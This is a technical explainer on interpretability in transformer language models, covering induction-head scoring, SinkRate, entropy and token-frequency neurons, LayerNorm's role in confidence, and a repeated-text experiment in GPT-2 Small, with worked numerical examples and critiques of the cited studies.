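A copying score measures a head's output using its output-value matrix, $W_{OV}$, without any input text. Multiplying the embedding matrix, $W_{OV}$ and the output matrix $W_U$ gives a table with a row and a column for each token in the vocabulary. Each entry is how much attending to one token changes the logit of another. The diagonal holds each token's effect on its own logit, which is mostly positive in a copying head and mostly negative in a suppressing one.

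One can summarise this table by its eigenvalues, as Elhage and colleagues did in their two-layer models. *Query-Key and Output-Value Circuits*, a set of notes on their framework, uses the share of eigenvalues that are positive. A LessWrong post, *an induction head in disguise chasing grammar in a character*, starts from the sum of their real parts. These two measures can disagree. If a small table had eigenvalues of 8, −1 and −1, only a third would be positive, but their sum would be 6, which suggests copying. A copying score also doesn't measure where the head attends, so a head can have a high score and copy the wrong token every time.

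A measure of both halves at once is the head's direct contribution to the logit of the token it should copy. Chen and colleagues compute it on random sequences that repeat. For one sequence, it is

$$f = \sum_t r_t \cdot W_U[:, y_t]$$

Here $r_t$ is the vector the head adds to the residual stream at position $t$, $y_t$ is the token that followed the most recent earlier occurrence of the current token, and $W_U[:, y_t]$ is the column for $y_t$ in the output matrix. $f$ is low if the head attends to the wrong position, or if it attends to the right one but its output does little to raise the logit of $y_t$. Like other forms of direct logit attribution, $f$ leaves out any effect the head has through the final LayerNorm's divisor or through later components.

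### Testing the two kinds of probe

Chen and colleagues also compared this measure with one based on attention alone. Their method, mechanistic data attribution, estimates how much each training sample helped a particular head to form. They choose a probe $f$, a number that is high when the head does its job, and estimate how $f$ would change if a training sample $z$ counted slightly more:

$$\mathcal{I}(z) = -\nabla \mathcal{L}(z)^{\top} H^{-1}\, \nabla f$$

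$\mathcal{L}(z)$ is the model's loss on the sample, and $H$ approximately describes the curvature of the training loss. All the gradients are with respect to the head's weights only. A sample therefore gets a high value if training on it would push those weights in a direction that increases $f$.

To check these estimates, the researchers retrained four Pythia models with 14 to 160 million parameters. When they duplicated the most influential samples, at most 10% of the total, induction heads formed sooner. When they blocked the models from learning from those samples, the heads formed later. Doing the same with randomly chosen samples made almost no difference.

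Chen and colleagues then replaced the logit probe with a prefix-matching score, which depends only on the query and key weights. Samples selected this way affected the formation of induction heads less than those selected with the logit probe. A control set with the same repeated pairs and triples of tokens also did worse. They conclude that matching alone does not capture what an induction head does.

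This is good evidence that the writing half matters for finding the data that builds a head. It is weaker evidence against using the induction score to find heads in a finished model, which is a different task. Chen and colleagues themselves use the attention score to choose heads and follow them through training.

The influential samples also help show how realistic the random-token test is. In the 14-million-parameter model they were highly repetitive. Many were XML, LaTeX or code, and some repeated a meaningless string such as "Aczg", so the test resembles some of the text the model was trained on. In OLMo-2 models with 1 and 7 billion parameters, the top samples were more often templates, tables of months and values, or fragments of markup in which the structure recurs but the tokens change. Chen and colleagues suggest that induction heads in larger models may be less tied to exact repetition,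 though they looked only at a selection of top samples and did not retrain these larger models. If they are right, a score based on exact repeats misses more of what induction heads do in larger models.

### Whether the model copies

One can also measure the loss on the second copy without examining the heads. If the tokens are drawn uniformly at random from GPT-2's vocabulary, no model can have an expected loss below about 10.8 nats on the first copy. A model that copies perfectly has a loss near zero on the second. The drop in loss from the first copy to the second measures how well the whole model copies, whichever components are responsible. It does not necessarily track the number of induction heads, as the Copy-Paste models showed.

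Olsson and colleagues use a similar comparison for ordinary text. Their in-context learning score is the loss on the 500th token minus the loss on the 50th, averaged over many texts. A more negative score means the model gains more from the additional context. As they acknowledge, the score does not isolate any specific behaviour, since a model can also use the context to work out the topic or the language. In Chen and colleagues' retraining experiments, a close variant of this score improved when induction heads formed sooner and worsened when they formed later. Chen and colleagues do not rule out that the change in training data affected the score and the timing of the heads separately.

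### Text without a planned repeat

Ordinary text has no second copy from which to determine where an induction head should attend. One can search for earlier occurrences of the current token. Godey and Artzi report that about 60% of the tokens in FineWeb-Edu, a large collection of web text, appear earlier in their 4,000-token context. But earlier occurrences of common words are followed by many different tokens, and when a match is only approximate, there is no repeated token to search for.

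A common alternative is to look for signs that the head is idle, such as most of its attention going to the first token. That token's value vector is usually small, so a head with 95% of its attention there probably adds little to the residual stream.

The first token is not the only place where attention collects. In Mistral-7B, Kuleshova and colleagues found heads whose attention also collected on newlines, and they report the same for punctuation marks and brackets. Their measure, SinkRate, therefore considers every position and takes the one that receives the most attention. They use it to flag answers that a supplied document does not support, so they compute it over the tokens of an answer. For a text of $T$ tokens whose last $n$ are the answer, it is

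$$\mathrm{SinkRate} = \max_j \frac{1}{w_j} \sum_{i=T-n+1}^{T} a_{i,j}, \qquad w_j = \min(n,\; T-j+1)$$

The sum is the total attention that position $j$ receives from the answer. The divisor $w_j$ is the number of answer tokens that can attend to $j$. Every answer token can attend to a position in the prompt, but only the last one can attend to the last position. Dividing by $w_j$ turns the sum into an average, so long answers don't get higher values just because they have more rows to add.

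Suppose the prompt has four tokens and the answer has three. An idle head might have these weights, where a dash marks a later position that the head cannot attend to:

| Attention from | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Position 5 | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0 | 0 | 0.1 | – | – |
| Position 6 | 0.7 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0 | 0 | 0.1 | – |
| Position 7 | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0 | 0 | 0.1 |
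| Sum | 2.1 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| $w_j$ | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Average | 0.70 | 0.10 | 0.07 | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.05 | 0.10 |

The largest average is 0.70, at position 1, so the SinkRate is 0.70. Another head might copy positions 2, 3 and 4 in turn, with a weight of 0.9 each time and the remaining 0.1 on position 1. Each copied position receives 0.9 from one answer token and nothing from the other two, so its average is 0.30. The SinkRate is 0.30, and this head counts as more active.

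### When SinkRate misleads

A head with a high SinkRate counts as idle, but its output could be essential. If the question is about a particular person, for example, every token of the answer may depend on that person's name, and a head that attends to the name throughout the answer would have a high SinkRate. The measure uses only the attention weights, so it does not distinguish attention to a name from attention to a newline.

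A low SinkRate is ambiguous too. A head that spreads its attention evenly over a hundred tokens has a SinkRate close to zero without copying any of them. Kuleshova and colleagues therefore compute SinkRate only for heads that already have high induction scores. For these heads, a low SinkRate is a reasonable hint of copying, but it is still an inference from behaviour on random tokens.

Short answers cause a more basic problem. If the answer is a single token, $w_j$ is 1 everywhere, and the SinkRate is the head's largest attention weight. A head that puts 0.9 on the token it is copying gets 0.9, the same as a head that puts 0.9 on the first token. With three answer tokens, the copying head gets 0.3, and with thirty different tokens to copy it could get 0.03. The formula as written also starts at the first answer token, so it omits the last prompt position, where the model chooses that token.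 This hardly matters for a long summary, but for a one-word answer it omits the only step that produced the word.

As a side effect of the length correction, a single large weight on the last position can set the SinkRate for the whole answer, because only one answer token can attend to that position. If the last row in the table put 0.9 on position 7 and 0.1 on position 1, the SinkRate would rise to 0.9, even though the head's attention to the first token had fallen.

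Kuleshova and colleagues describe SinkRate as a proxy for induction-head activity. They note that it may stay fairly high on correct yes-or-no answers, and they explain this by saying that such answers depend more on reasoning than on copying. The formula's behaviour on very short answers could also produce this pattern, and their explanation does not rule this out.

### What a high score leaves open

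None of these measures shows that a head affects the model's output on a particular input. The induction score measures a head's attention on random tokens, so a head with a high score may still be inactive on the text being studied. Even when the head attends to the right token, it may write only a small vector to the residual stream.

An induction head may change the model's prediction much less when other heads have already promoted the same token, even if its own attention and output stay the same. Suppose four tokens start with equal logits and an induction head adds 1.5 to one of them. If it is the only head copying, it raises that token's probability from 0.25 to 0.60. If other heads have already added 4.5 to the token's logit, it raises the probability only from 0.97 to 0.99.

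On inputs built for copying, the score can still be a good guide to a head's effect on the model's output. Chen and colleagues gave the 14-million-parameter Pythia model a random three-token pattern, some other tokens and then the first two tokens of the pattern again. They measured how far the third token's logit fell when they set one induction head's output to zero. During training, this drop grew at the same time as the head's score, and changes to the training data affected both in the same way.

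The relation was much weaker in the larger models that Bajaj and colleagues tested with shuffled word lists. In the instruction-tuned Qwen, the probability of the word that had followed the repeated word fell from 0.42% with one high-scoring head ablated to 0.014% with thirty. In the tuned Mistral, it rose from 2.4% with twenty heads ablated to 3.3% with forty. In the tuned Llama, it stayed at about 0.065% with up to fifty heads ablated. Llama's heads had a higher average induction score than Qwen's, but the model gave that word barely any extra probability even before ablation, so there was little copying to remove.

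## The neurons that adjust confidence

Heads that copy and heads that suppress copies change a model's confidence by raising or lowering the logits of particular tokens. Entropy neurons in the last layer change confidence while barely changing the order of the tokens. They first attracted attention because their large output weights seem to have very little effect.

The output of a last-layer neuron passes only through the final LayerNorm and the output matrix, so one would expect a neuron with large output weights to raise or lower the logits of some tokens considerably. In *VISIT*, a paper about drawing a model's computation as a graph, Katz and Belinkov (2023) reported neurons that are active on every input and suggested that they act as "regularization vectors". If they are right, these neurons add roughly the same vector to the residual stream for any text and have no particular connection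 to confidence.

Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues (2024), in *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*, found the same kind of neuron by looking for large weights. Training usually includes weight decay, a penalty on large weights, so a neuron that keeps large weights is probably useful for something. Most of the neurons with the largest weights mainly responded to the start of the text. But the neuron with the 15th largest weights in one medium-sized GPT-2 model had a more even effect on the logits than any other neuron in the model. It changed each token's logit very little relative to the others.

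Gurnee and colleagues fixed this neuron's activation at a series of values and compared the results with those for 20 random neurons from the last two layers. At higher values, the LayerNorm's divisor grew sharply and the entropy of the prediction rose, while the rank of the correct token hardly changed. The loss went up or down depending on whether the model had been underconfident or overconfident. A second neuron, which the researchers called an anti-entropy neuron, writes in nearly the opposite direction and had the opposite effect on the divisor and on entropy.

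Gurnee and colleagues point out that forcing a neuron to a chosen value doesn't show what the neuron does on ordinary text. They also saw cases in which raising the entropy neuron's activation lowered the entropy, so they suspected that the true mechanism was more complicated.

### Two ways to pick them out

Stolfo and colleagues use the neuron's weights to measure how evenly it affects the logits. Write $u_t$ for the column of the output matrix $W_U$ that belongs to token $t$. The measure is

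$$\mathrm{LogitVar}(w_{\text{out}}) = \operatorname{Var}_t\!\left(\frac{w_{\text{out}} \cdot u_t}{\|w_{\text{out}}\|\,\|u_t\|}\right)$$

The fraction is the cosine of the angle between the neuron's output vector and the token's column, and the variance is taken over the whole vocabulary. Suppose the vocabulary has four tokens. A neuron with cosines of 0.30, 0, 0 and −0.10 favours the first token and has a LogitVar of 0.0225. A neuron with cosines of 0.02, 0.01, 0.02 and 0.01 has a LogitVar of 0.000025. A third neuron, with a cosine of 0.20 for every token, has a LogitVar of zero even though it affects every logit. Zero is the right value here because adding the same amount to every logit doesn't change the softmax's output.

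Entropy neurons combine a low LogitVar with a large weight norm, the length of the vector $w_{\text{out}}$. The norm matters because LogitVar does not depend on the size of a neuron's weights, so a neuron with a low LogitVar and tiny weights may be unimportant. Stolfo and colleagues plotted the two quantities for the last layer of GPT-2 Small and selected six neurons that stood out on both.

The second measure depends on the direction of the neuron's output. A long vector can leave the logits nearly unchanged only if it points in a direction that the output matrix, $W_U$, shrinks almost to nothing. To look for such directions, Stolfo and colleagues computed the singular value decomposition of $W_U$. This gives 768 perpendicular directions in GPT-2 Small's residual stream, each with a singular value, which is the factor by which the matrix scales a vector in that direction when mapping it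 to logits. The values drop sharply to almost zero at around the 755th, which leaves about a dozen directions in which the model can write without changing the logits much. These directions form the model's effective null space, whereas in a true null space the singular values would be exactly zero.

The null-space fraction of a neuron is the share of its output vector's length that lies in these directions:

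$$\rho = \frac{\|V_0^{\top} w_{\text{out}}\|}{\|w_{\text{out}}\|}$$

Here $V_0$ holds the $k$ directions with the smallest singular values, where $k$ is 12 for GPT-2 Small and 40 for LLaMA2 7B, about 1% of that model's dimensions. A neuron with $\rho = 1$ writes only into the null space, while a random direction in GPT-2 Small would have a $\rho$ of about $\sqrt{12/768}$, or 0.125. In GPT-2 Small, the six neurons selected with LogitVar write almost exclusively into the null space, so selecting by either measure gives the same neurons.

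Surprisingly, the trained output matrix barely uses these directions, although the model could use them to tell tokens apart. Stolfo and colleagues suspect that dropout, which randomly blanks out parts of the residual stream during training, encourages the model to store information redundantly. They compared two versions of Pythia 160M that differed only in dropout. The output matrix of the version with dropout had lower singular values, and the gap was widest for the ten or so smallest. They expect entropy neurons to be more common in models trained with dropout, but they compared only one pair of models and examined only the output matrices.

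### One vector that shrinks every logit

Suppose that before the final LayerNorm the residual stream has a length of 100, and that an entropy neuron adds a vector of length 75 at right angles to it. By Pythagoras, the new length is

$$\sqrt{100^2 + 75^2} = 125$$

For a vector of 768 numbers with a mean of zero, the LayerNorm divides by the vector's length over $\sqrt{768}$. When the length grows from 100 to 125, this divisor grows from 3.61 to 4.51, so everything that was already in the stream is multiplied by 0.8. The output matrix maps the neuron's own vector to nearly zero, so all the logits shrink by a fifth, apart from a fixed part that comes from the LayerNorm's learned offset $\beta$.

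With three possible tokens, whose logits are 4, 2 and 0, the effect is as follows:

| Token | Logit | Probability | Loss if correct | Logit with neuron | Probability | Loss if correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| mat | 4 | 0.87 | 0.14 | 3.2 | 0.80 | 0.22 |
| sofa | 2 | 0.12 | 2.14 | 1.6 | 0.16 | 1.82 |
| moon | 0 | 0.02 | 4.14 | 0 | 0.03 | 3.42 |

The entropy rises from 0.44 to 0.58 nats, and "mat" is still the top prediction. Gurnee and colleagues compare this to raising the temperature, a number that users can divide a language model's logits by to make its output more varied. Multiplying the logits by 0.8 is the same as setting the temperature to 1.25. However, a user sets one temperature for the whole text, while the neuron's activation can change from token to token.

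The neuron's effect is not proportional to its activation. At half the activation, the added vector has a length of 37.5, the total length is about 107 and the factor is 0.94, so the reduction is only about a third as large. The factor also depends on the length of the rest of the stream. If that length were 200, a vector of length 75 would give a factor of 0.94.

Anti-entropy neurons work the same way in reverse. If the stream already contains a component of length 75 in the null space, a neuron that writes the opposite vector removes it, so the stream's length falls from 125 to 100 and the logits grow by a quarter. Such cancellation may also explain why Gurnee and colleagues sometimes saw entropy fall as they raised the entropy neuron's activation. If other components have written in the opposite direction, the neuron shortens the stream until it has cancelled what they wrote.

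### Freezing the divisor

If this account is right, an entropy neuron should lose most of its effect when the LayerNorm's divisor can't respond to it. Stolfo and colleagues tested this by ablating neurons twice. In the first run, they replaced the neuron's activation $n$ with its average $\bar{n}$ and let the rest of the model respond as usual. In the second, they made the same replacement but kept the divisor at the value it had before. With $x$ for the final residual stream and $x^{-}$ for the stream after the replacement, the two measures are

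$$x^{-} = x + (\bar{n} - n)\, w_{\text{out}}$$

$$\mathrm{TE} = \mathbb{E}\,\bigl|\mathcal{L}(x) - \mathcal{L}(x^{-})\bigr|, \qquad \mathrm{DE} = \mathbb{E}\,\bigl|\mathcal{L}(x) - \mathcal{L}_{\text{frozen}}(x^{-})\bigr|$$

$\mathcal{L}$ is the loss on the next token. TE, the total effect, is the average size of the change in loss when everything can respond. DE, the direct effect, is the change that remains with the divisor frozen. The fraction $1 - \mathrm{DE}/\mathrm{TE}$ is the share of the effect that depends on the LayerNorm. In the example with "mat", removing the neuron's vector with the divisor frozen would change nothing, so the fraction would be 1. For a neuron that mainly adds to the logit of one token, freezing the divisor makes little difference, so the fraction would be close to 0.

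The experiment used 25,600 tokens of web text and compared the six selected entropy neurons in GPT-2 Small with 100 random neurons. For the random neurons, the total and direct effects were about the same. For the entropy neurons, the direct effect was much smaller than the total effect, and in some cases only a small fraction of it.

The random neurons were not chosen to match the entropy neurons in weight norm. Any neuron with a long enough output vector will change the divisor, so the comparison alone doesn't show that the vector's direction matters. Better evidence comes from Stolfo and colleagues' plot of all the last-layer neurons in GPT-2 Small, where those with the highest null-space fraction also had the largest share of their effect through the LayerNorm.

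The ablation is also evidence that these neurons do not add a constant vector. Replacing an activation with its average preserves any constant contribution, so a neuron with the same activation on every token would have a total effect of zero. The loss changed, so the activations must vary with the text in a way that affects the predictions. This makes sense because training could have produced a constant reduction of the logits more simply by scaling down the output matrix.

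In other models, the part of the effect that goes through the LayerNorm differs a good deal:

| Models | Part of entropy neurons' effect through the LayerNorm |
|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small, LLaMA2 7B, Phi-2 | about 80% |
| Pythia 410M and 1B, Gemma 2B | about 30–40% |

In LLaMA2 7B, ablating the neurons with a large LayerNorm effect changed the entropy but rarely changed the top prediction, as expected from the example. In Pythia and Gemma, well over half of the effect remains when the divisor is frozen, so the neurons mostly act on the logits of particular tokens. Stolfo and colleagues think differences in architecture and training may explain why the models differ, but the only factor they compared was dropout. A finding about entropy neurons in GPT-2 Small is therefore more likely to hold for LLaMA than for Pythia.

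The fractions are approximate because TE and DE are averages of absolute changes and don't add up like parts of a whole. If a neuron's direct effect on the logits and its effect through the divisor oppose each other on a given token, the direct effect can exceed the total.

Attention heads change the divisor too. In *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*, Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025) removed the output of each attention head in GPT-2 Small from the final stream and recorded how the logit of the correct token changed. They also computed this change with the divisor held constant, as direct logit attribution does. The two changes differed on average by about 49% of the size of the effect.

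### Insurance against confident mistakes

In the example, the neuron raises the loss by only 0.07 if the model is right and the correct word is "mat", but lowers it by 0.72 if the model is badly wrong and the correct word is "moon".

Stolfo and colleagues tested one of the strongest entropy neurons in GPT-2 Small, number 2378 in layer 11, which also responds strongly to repeated text. Whenever its activation rose above average on ordinary web text, they reset it to the average. The loss fell slightly where the model had predicted correctly and rose where it had given a wrong token high probability. In one passage, the model gave "otherapy" a high probability after the token "Mes". A different token followed, and the neuron, which was active at that point, reduced the loss. The strongest entropy neuron in LLaMA2 7B behaved the same way.

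The pattern does not mean that the neuron detects mistakes, because shrinking the logits usually raises the loss a little on a correct prediction and lowers it more on a wrong one, whatever caused the shrinking. Whether this reduces the loss overall depends on how often the model is wrong where the neuron is active. To show that a neuron improves calibration, one would have to compare those places with the rest of the text.

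### Neurons that follow token frequency

When a model has little information about the next token, it can base its prediction on how common each token is. Stolfo and colleagues found that Pythia 410M does roughly this. Across 10,000 tokens, the higher the entropy of its prediction, the closer the prediction was to the overall token frequencies in its training data. They used Pythia because its training data, the Pile, had been publicly released, so they could count the tokens.

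Neurons that move the prediction towards or away from these frequencies would also change confidence, and their effect would not depend on the LayerNorm. To look for them, the researchers took the logarithm of each token's frequency and subtracted the average logarithm over the vocabulary. The result, $v_{\text{freq}}$, is a list of logit changes, positive for common tokens and negative for rare ones. Adding it to equal logits would make the prediction match the frequency distribution exactly.

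The test for these neurons follows the test for entropy neurons, with the frequency direction in place of the divisor. Write $l$ for the original logits and $l^{-}$ for the logits after replacing a neuron's activation with its average. To hold the frequency direction constant, the researchers put back whatever the ablation changed along it:

$$\tilde{l} = l^{-} + \frac{(l - l^{-}) \cdot v_{\text{freq}}}{\|v_{\text{freq}}\|^2}\; v_{\text{freq}}$$

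If $\tilde{l}$ gives nearly the same loss as the original logits, the neuron's effect came mostly from changing how much the model favours common tokens. In the last layer of Pythia 410M, several neurons lost a substantial part of their effect in this test, and Stolfo and colleagues named them token frequency neurons. Ablating them changed the distance between the prediction and the frequency distribution about as much as ablating some of the entropy neurons did. The researchers also found token frequency neurons in GPT-2 Small and Pythia 1B.

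One of them, neuron 417 in layer 23, lowers the model's confidence and brings its predictions closer to the token frequency distribution. Its weights suppress common tokens, although moving toward that distribution would seem to require promoting them. Stolfo and colleagues conclude that the model, on average, predicts common tokens more often than their frequency justifies.

Suppose a language has only three words, "the", "boat" and "waxwing", which make up 60%, 30% and 10% of all text. Their entries in $v_{\text{freq}}$ are 0.83, 0.14 and −0.96. If the model overestimates the most common word and predicts 78%, 20% and 2%, subtracting $v_{\text{freq}}$ from its logits gives 60%, 30% and 10%, and the entropy rises from 0.59 to 0.90. If the model had started from equal probabilities, it would have needed to add $v_{\text{freq}}$ to reach the same distribution, and the entropy would have fallen.

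Token frequency neurons can therefore change which token ranks first, which entropy neurons hardly do. Their effect on a copied token should depend on how common the token is. Neuron 417 would lower the probability of a copied "the", but it could raise that of a copied surname such as "Holm".

Other late neurons adjust the model's confidence in narrower groups of tokens. Gurnee and colleagues found "suppression neurons" that lower the logits of one kind of token, such as years or tokens containing an opening bracket. They become common in the last few layers, after layers in which neurons more often promote groups of tokens. The neurons that suppress years are more active when the next token is a year. Gurnee and colleagues suggest that these neurons respond when a year is plausible but not certain, and that several promoting and suppressing neurons together give a better estimate than any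 one of them. The copy-suppressing head in GPT-2 Small has a similar role, since it is also active when the token it suppresses is a plausible prediction.

### After instruction tuning

Instruction-tuned models are often more confident than their base models, and changes to entropy neurons could explain why. In *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs*, Du, Li and colleagues (2025) looked for such changes in three model families: Llama-2-7B, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B.

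In each model, Du and colleagues took the quarter of last-layer neurons with the largest weight norm and kept the ten with the lowest LogitVar. They then compared each base model with its instruction-tuned version and, in two of the families, with a version that had only been fine-tuned on example answers. At least eight of the ten neurons were the same in each of the five comparisons. The shared neurons also had almost the same combination of weight norm and LogitVar, differing on average by less than 1% in four comparisons and by about 2% in the Llama-2 one. They conclude that entropy neurons cannot explain the difference in confidence.

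This conclusion goes further than the comparison allows. A tuned model starts from the weights of the base model, so the same neurons would likely stand out afterwards. LogitVar and weight norm also depend only on the output side of a neuron. Its effect on a given text depends on its activation, which is determined by its input weights and by what the earlier layers compute. The same ten neurons could be less active after tuning and leave the model more confident, and this comparison would not detect it. Testing this would require measuring the activations in both models on the same text, or ablating the neurons and comparing the change in entropy.

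### GPT-2 without LayerNorm

Baroni and colleagues tested the LayerNorm route more drastically by removing LayerNorm from GPT-2. They replaced the divisor, which normally depends on the text, with a fixed number close to its average. Replacing every LayerNorm at once destroys the model, so they replaced one at a time and trained the model a little further after each step. They finished with the final LayerNorm, which entropy neurons depend on. For comparison, they trained other copies of GPT-2 for the same additional amount with LayerNorm in place.

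The models still worked. The average loss on a filtered version of the Pile was:

| Model | Original | Extra training, LayerNorm kept | Extra training, LayerNorm removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 2.790 | 2.811 | 2.876 |
| GPT-2 Medium | 2.539 | 2.572 | 2.635 |
| GPT-2 Large | 2.435 | 2.507 | 2.516 |
| GPT-2 XL | 2.374 | 2.382 | 2.399 |

Some of the increase in loss comes from the extra training, which used different text. Removing the LayerNorm raised the loss by 0.06 nats in the two smaller models and by 0.01 to 0.02 nats in the two larger ones, compared with the models that kept it. Longer training did not eliminate the difference. Baroni and colleagues conclude that the LayerNorm "cannot play a substantial role in language modeling".

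On the unfiltered Pile, the XL model without LayerNorm had an average loss of 130, although its median loss was close to the original's. Almost all of that average came from three of the 10,000 text samples. They contained tokens, such as tabs and page breaks, that were missing from the text used for the extra training, and at some of these tokens the loss reached millions of nats. LayerNorm brings every residual stream to about the same length, which limits how large a logit can get. With a fixed divisor there is no such limit, so a very long vector can produce almost unlimited confidence in a wrong answer.

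The change in confidence on ordinary text was clearest in GPT-2 Medium. Without LayerNorm, its entropy fell from 2.86 to 2.53 nats, and its calibration error, the average gap between confidence and accuracy, rose from about 0.019 to 0.034. (The paper prints 0.0019 for the original model, but gives a confidence interval of 0.018 to 0.020.) The change was slight in GPT-2 XL. Entropy was 2.396 nats in the original model, 2.381 without LayerNorm and 2.358 with extra training alone, so the model without LayerNorm was less confident than the one given only extra training. Its calibration error was still slightly higher, at 0.025 compared with 0.022 for the other two models.

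After the procedure, the entropy neurons in GPT-2 Small and Medium still had large weights and a low LogitVar, and they still wrote mostly into the null space. But in the models without LayerNorm, replacing their activations with the average had almost no effect. In the original GPT-2 Medium, doing this to the top three neurons lowered the entropy by more than 3% and changed the loss by only 0.1%. In the version without LayerNorm, neither changed.

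This is strong evidence that the neurons work through the LayerNorm, because their weights kept their characteristic form after it was removed. The extra training had some influence as well, since the neurons' effect also shrank in the models that kept the LayerNorm. Those models had a slightly smaller null space. Baroni and colleagues report that ablating the top three neurons in the original GPT-2 XL shifted its confidence in the opposite direction from the smaller models. However, their description of that direction conflicts with their own result for GPT-2 Medium, so the exception is hard to interpret.

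The loss of these neurons explains only part of the overconfidence. In GPT-2 Medium, the 3% that the top three neurons account for is a little under 0.1 nats, while the entropy fell by 0.33 nats. In GPT-2 Small, Baroni and colleagues ablated the top three neurons in the model that had kept its LayerNorm. Its entropy then matched that of the model without LayerNorm, at about 2.785 nats, but the two models' losses still differed by about 0.06 nats. The researchers suggest that the attention heads and other neurons, which had always received inputs of a standard size, may have become worse at estimating uncertainty once that size could vary.

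## The repeated-text experiment in GPT-2 Small

Entropy neurons can lower a model's confidence, but something earlier in the model has to activate them. Induction heads are an obvious candidate, since one of the strongest entropy neurons in GPT-2 Small responds strongly to repeated text. In June 2024, Stolfo and colleagues published what appears to be the first test of this link, as a case study in their paper on confidence neurons. They presented the paper at NeurIPS later that year. Others have since built on the result. *Context Copying Modulation* (2025), which studies conflicts between supplied text and what a model learned in training, calls the result "preliminary findings", and Kuleshova and colleagues ran a similar test on answers drawn from documents.

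### One hundred tokens, twice

Stolfo and colleagues took 100-token passages from C4, a large collection of web text, and repeated each one immediately, so position 130 in the 200-token sequence holds the same token as position 30. Web text is partly predictable on a first reading, unlike the random tokens that researchers use to score induction heads, so the model already has some confidence in the first copy. The number of sequences is given as 100 in the main text and 500 in the appendix. The standard errors would be about 2.2 times smaller with 500, but the main effects are large enough that this makes little difference.

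The researchers tracked the fall in loss and entropy on the second copy, along with the activations of the six entropy neurons they had selected by their output weights. They write 11.2378 for neuron 2378 in layer 11, the last layer of GPT-2 Small. For four of the six (11.584, 11.2123, 11.2378 and 11.2910), average activation differed substantially between the first and second copies.

Of the 3,072 neurons in the last layer, entropy neurons were among those whose activation changed most. The same was true in LLaMA2 7B. Entropy neurons were selected using only their output weights, which did not guarantee that their activation would change so much on repeated text.

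The second copy also comes after 100 tokens of context, and models usually become somewhat more certain as a text goes on, even when nothing repeats. Comparing the two copies therefore measures the combined effect of repetition and added context. A later experiment in the case study separates the two effects by keeping the second half of the sequence and replacing the first half with unrelated text.

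### Holding a neuron at its earlier level

A change in activation doesn't show what a neuron does to the output. To measure that, Stolfo and colleagues capped one neuron at a time during the second copy, as they had capped 11.2378 on ordinary web text. If $n$ is the neuron's activation at some position and $\bar{n}_1$ is its average over the first copy, they replaced $n$ with

$$n' = \min(n,\; \bar{n}_1)$$

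They call this clipping. The difference in entropy between the normal and clipped runs is then due to the neuron's extra activity on repeated text.

Clipping neuron 11.2378 had by far the largest effect of the six. It reduced the entropy by up to 70%, so the neuron had been making the model considerably less certain. The 70% reduction is for the position where the effect was largest, so the average over the second copy must be lower.

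It is also a percentage of an entropy that is already low, so the change in probability can be modest. Suppose that four tokens are possible, that the copied token has a logit of 4 and that the others have a logit of 0. If clipping the neuron makes all logits larger by a factor of 1.375, the results are as follows:

| | Copied token's logit | Its probability | Entropy | Loss if it comes next | Loss if another token comes next |
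|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neuron active | 4.0 | 0.948 | 0.26 | 0.05 | 4.05 |
| Neuron clipped | 5.5 | 0.988 | 0.08 | 0.01 | 5.51 |

The entropy falls by 70%, while the copied token's probability rises only from 95% to 99%. Even this small change in probability could matter for the loss. Here the neuron's activity raises the loss by 0.04 nats when the copy is right and lowers it by 1.46 nats when the copy is wrong, so it reduces the average loss if copies fail in more than about 3% of cases.

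In the experiment, the second half of the text repeats the first exactly, so copying from the first half always gives the right token. Wherever the model ranks the copied token first, the neuron slightly increases the loss by lowering the model's confidence. This makes sense if the neuron developed on ordinary text, where repeats often break off. Stolfo and colleagues call 11.2378 a "hedging" neuron for this reason.

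### Shorter repeats in ordinary text

To check that the effect wasn't an artefact of copying whole passages, the researchers searched C4 for natural repeats. They selected 1,000 sequences in which a run of six tokens occurred twice, leaving out trivial runs that contained the same token more than once. They then clipped the entropy neurons as before, but to their activation on random text.

Neuron 11.2378 again had the largest effect, but clipping it reduced the entropy by at most 20%. Its activation also rose less than in the artificial sequences. The length of the repeat may explain much of this, because the neuron's activation grows over the course of a repeat, and a run of six tokens ends before it can grow much.

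The smaller figure is probably the better guide to how much the neuron matters on ordinary text. Even 20% may be high for typical repeats, because it is again the largest effect at any position and many natural repeats, such as a surname, are shorter than six tokens.

### Neurons that act in different directions

Not all of the entropy neurons restrain confidence on repeated text. Clipping 11.584 or 11.2123 slightly raised the entropy, so their extra activity had been making the model more certain.

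Stolfo and colleagues don't explain the difference in sign, but effects through LayerNorm can have either sign, as the anti-entropy neurons show. If 11.2378 has lengthened the residual stream from 100 to 125 by adding 75 in the null space, a second neuron that writes 10 in the opposite direction reduces the length to about 119, and the logits grow by about 5%. Whether 11.584 and 11.2123 work this way depends on the direction of their output weights relative to those of 11.2378.

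Neuron 11.2870, by contrast, is strongly active only on the first few tokens of a repeat, after which its activation falls. It raises the entropy in both the artificial and the natural sequences. The researchers suggest that it adds uncertainty when copying is least reliable. In the earlier example about Greta Holm, a second "Greta" might begin another mention of her or introduce Greta Berg. This uncertainty is less useful once several tokens in a row have matched.

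Because neuron 11.2870 is active early in the repeat, the length of the repeat affects which neurons seem important. A six-token repeat covers little more than this early stage, so 11.2870 stands out. A 100-token repeat favours neurons whose activation keeps rising. The neurons that changed most in the two settings partly overlapped.

The researchers clipped one neuron at a time and did not report the effect of clipping all six together. The combined effect probably has the same sign as the effect of clipping 11.2378, because the opposing effects were slight. But the neurons share a single divisor, so the combined effect may not equal the sum of the separate effects.

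### Token frequency neurons on repeated text

Stolfo and colleagues also repeated the experiment with six token frequency neurons in Pythia 410M, using 100 sequences made in the same way. Four of the neurons (87, 417, 2017 and 3412 in layer 23) became substantially more active in the second copy. Clipping three of them, all but 2017, raised the entropy more than clipping any of ten random neurons. The increases were around 10% or less, far smaller than the changes from clipping neuron 11.2378 in GPT-2 Small.

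On repeated text, then, these three neurons make the model more confident. The effect on the loss is also the opposite of neuron 11.2378's. Clipping neuron 417 slightly raised the loss on tokens the model had predicted well, and lowered it by more on tokens it had predicted badly.

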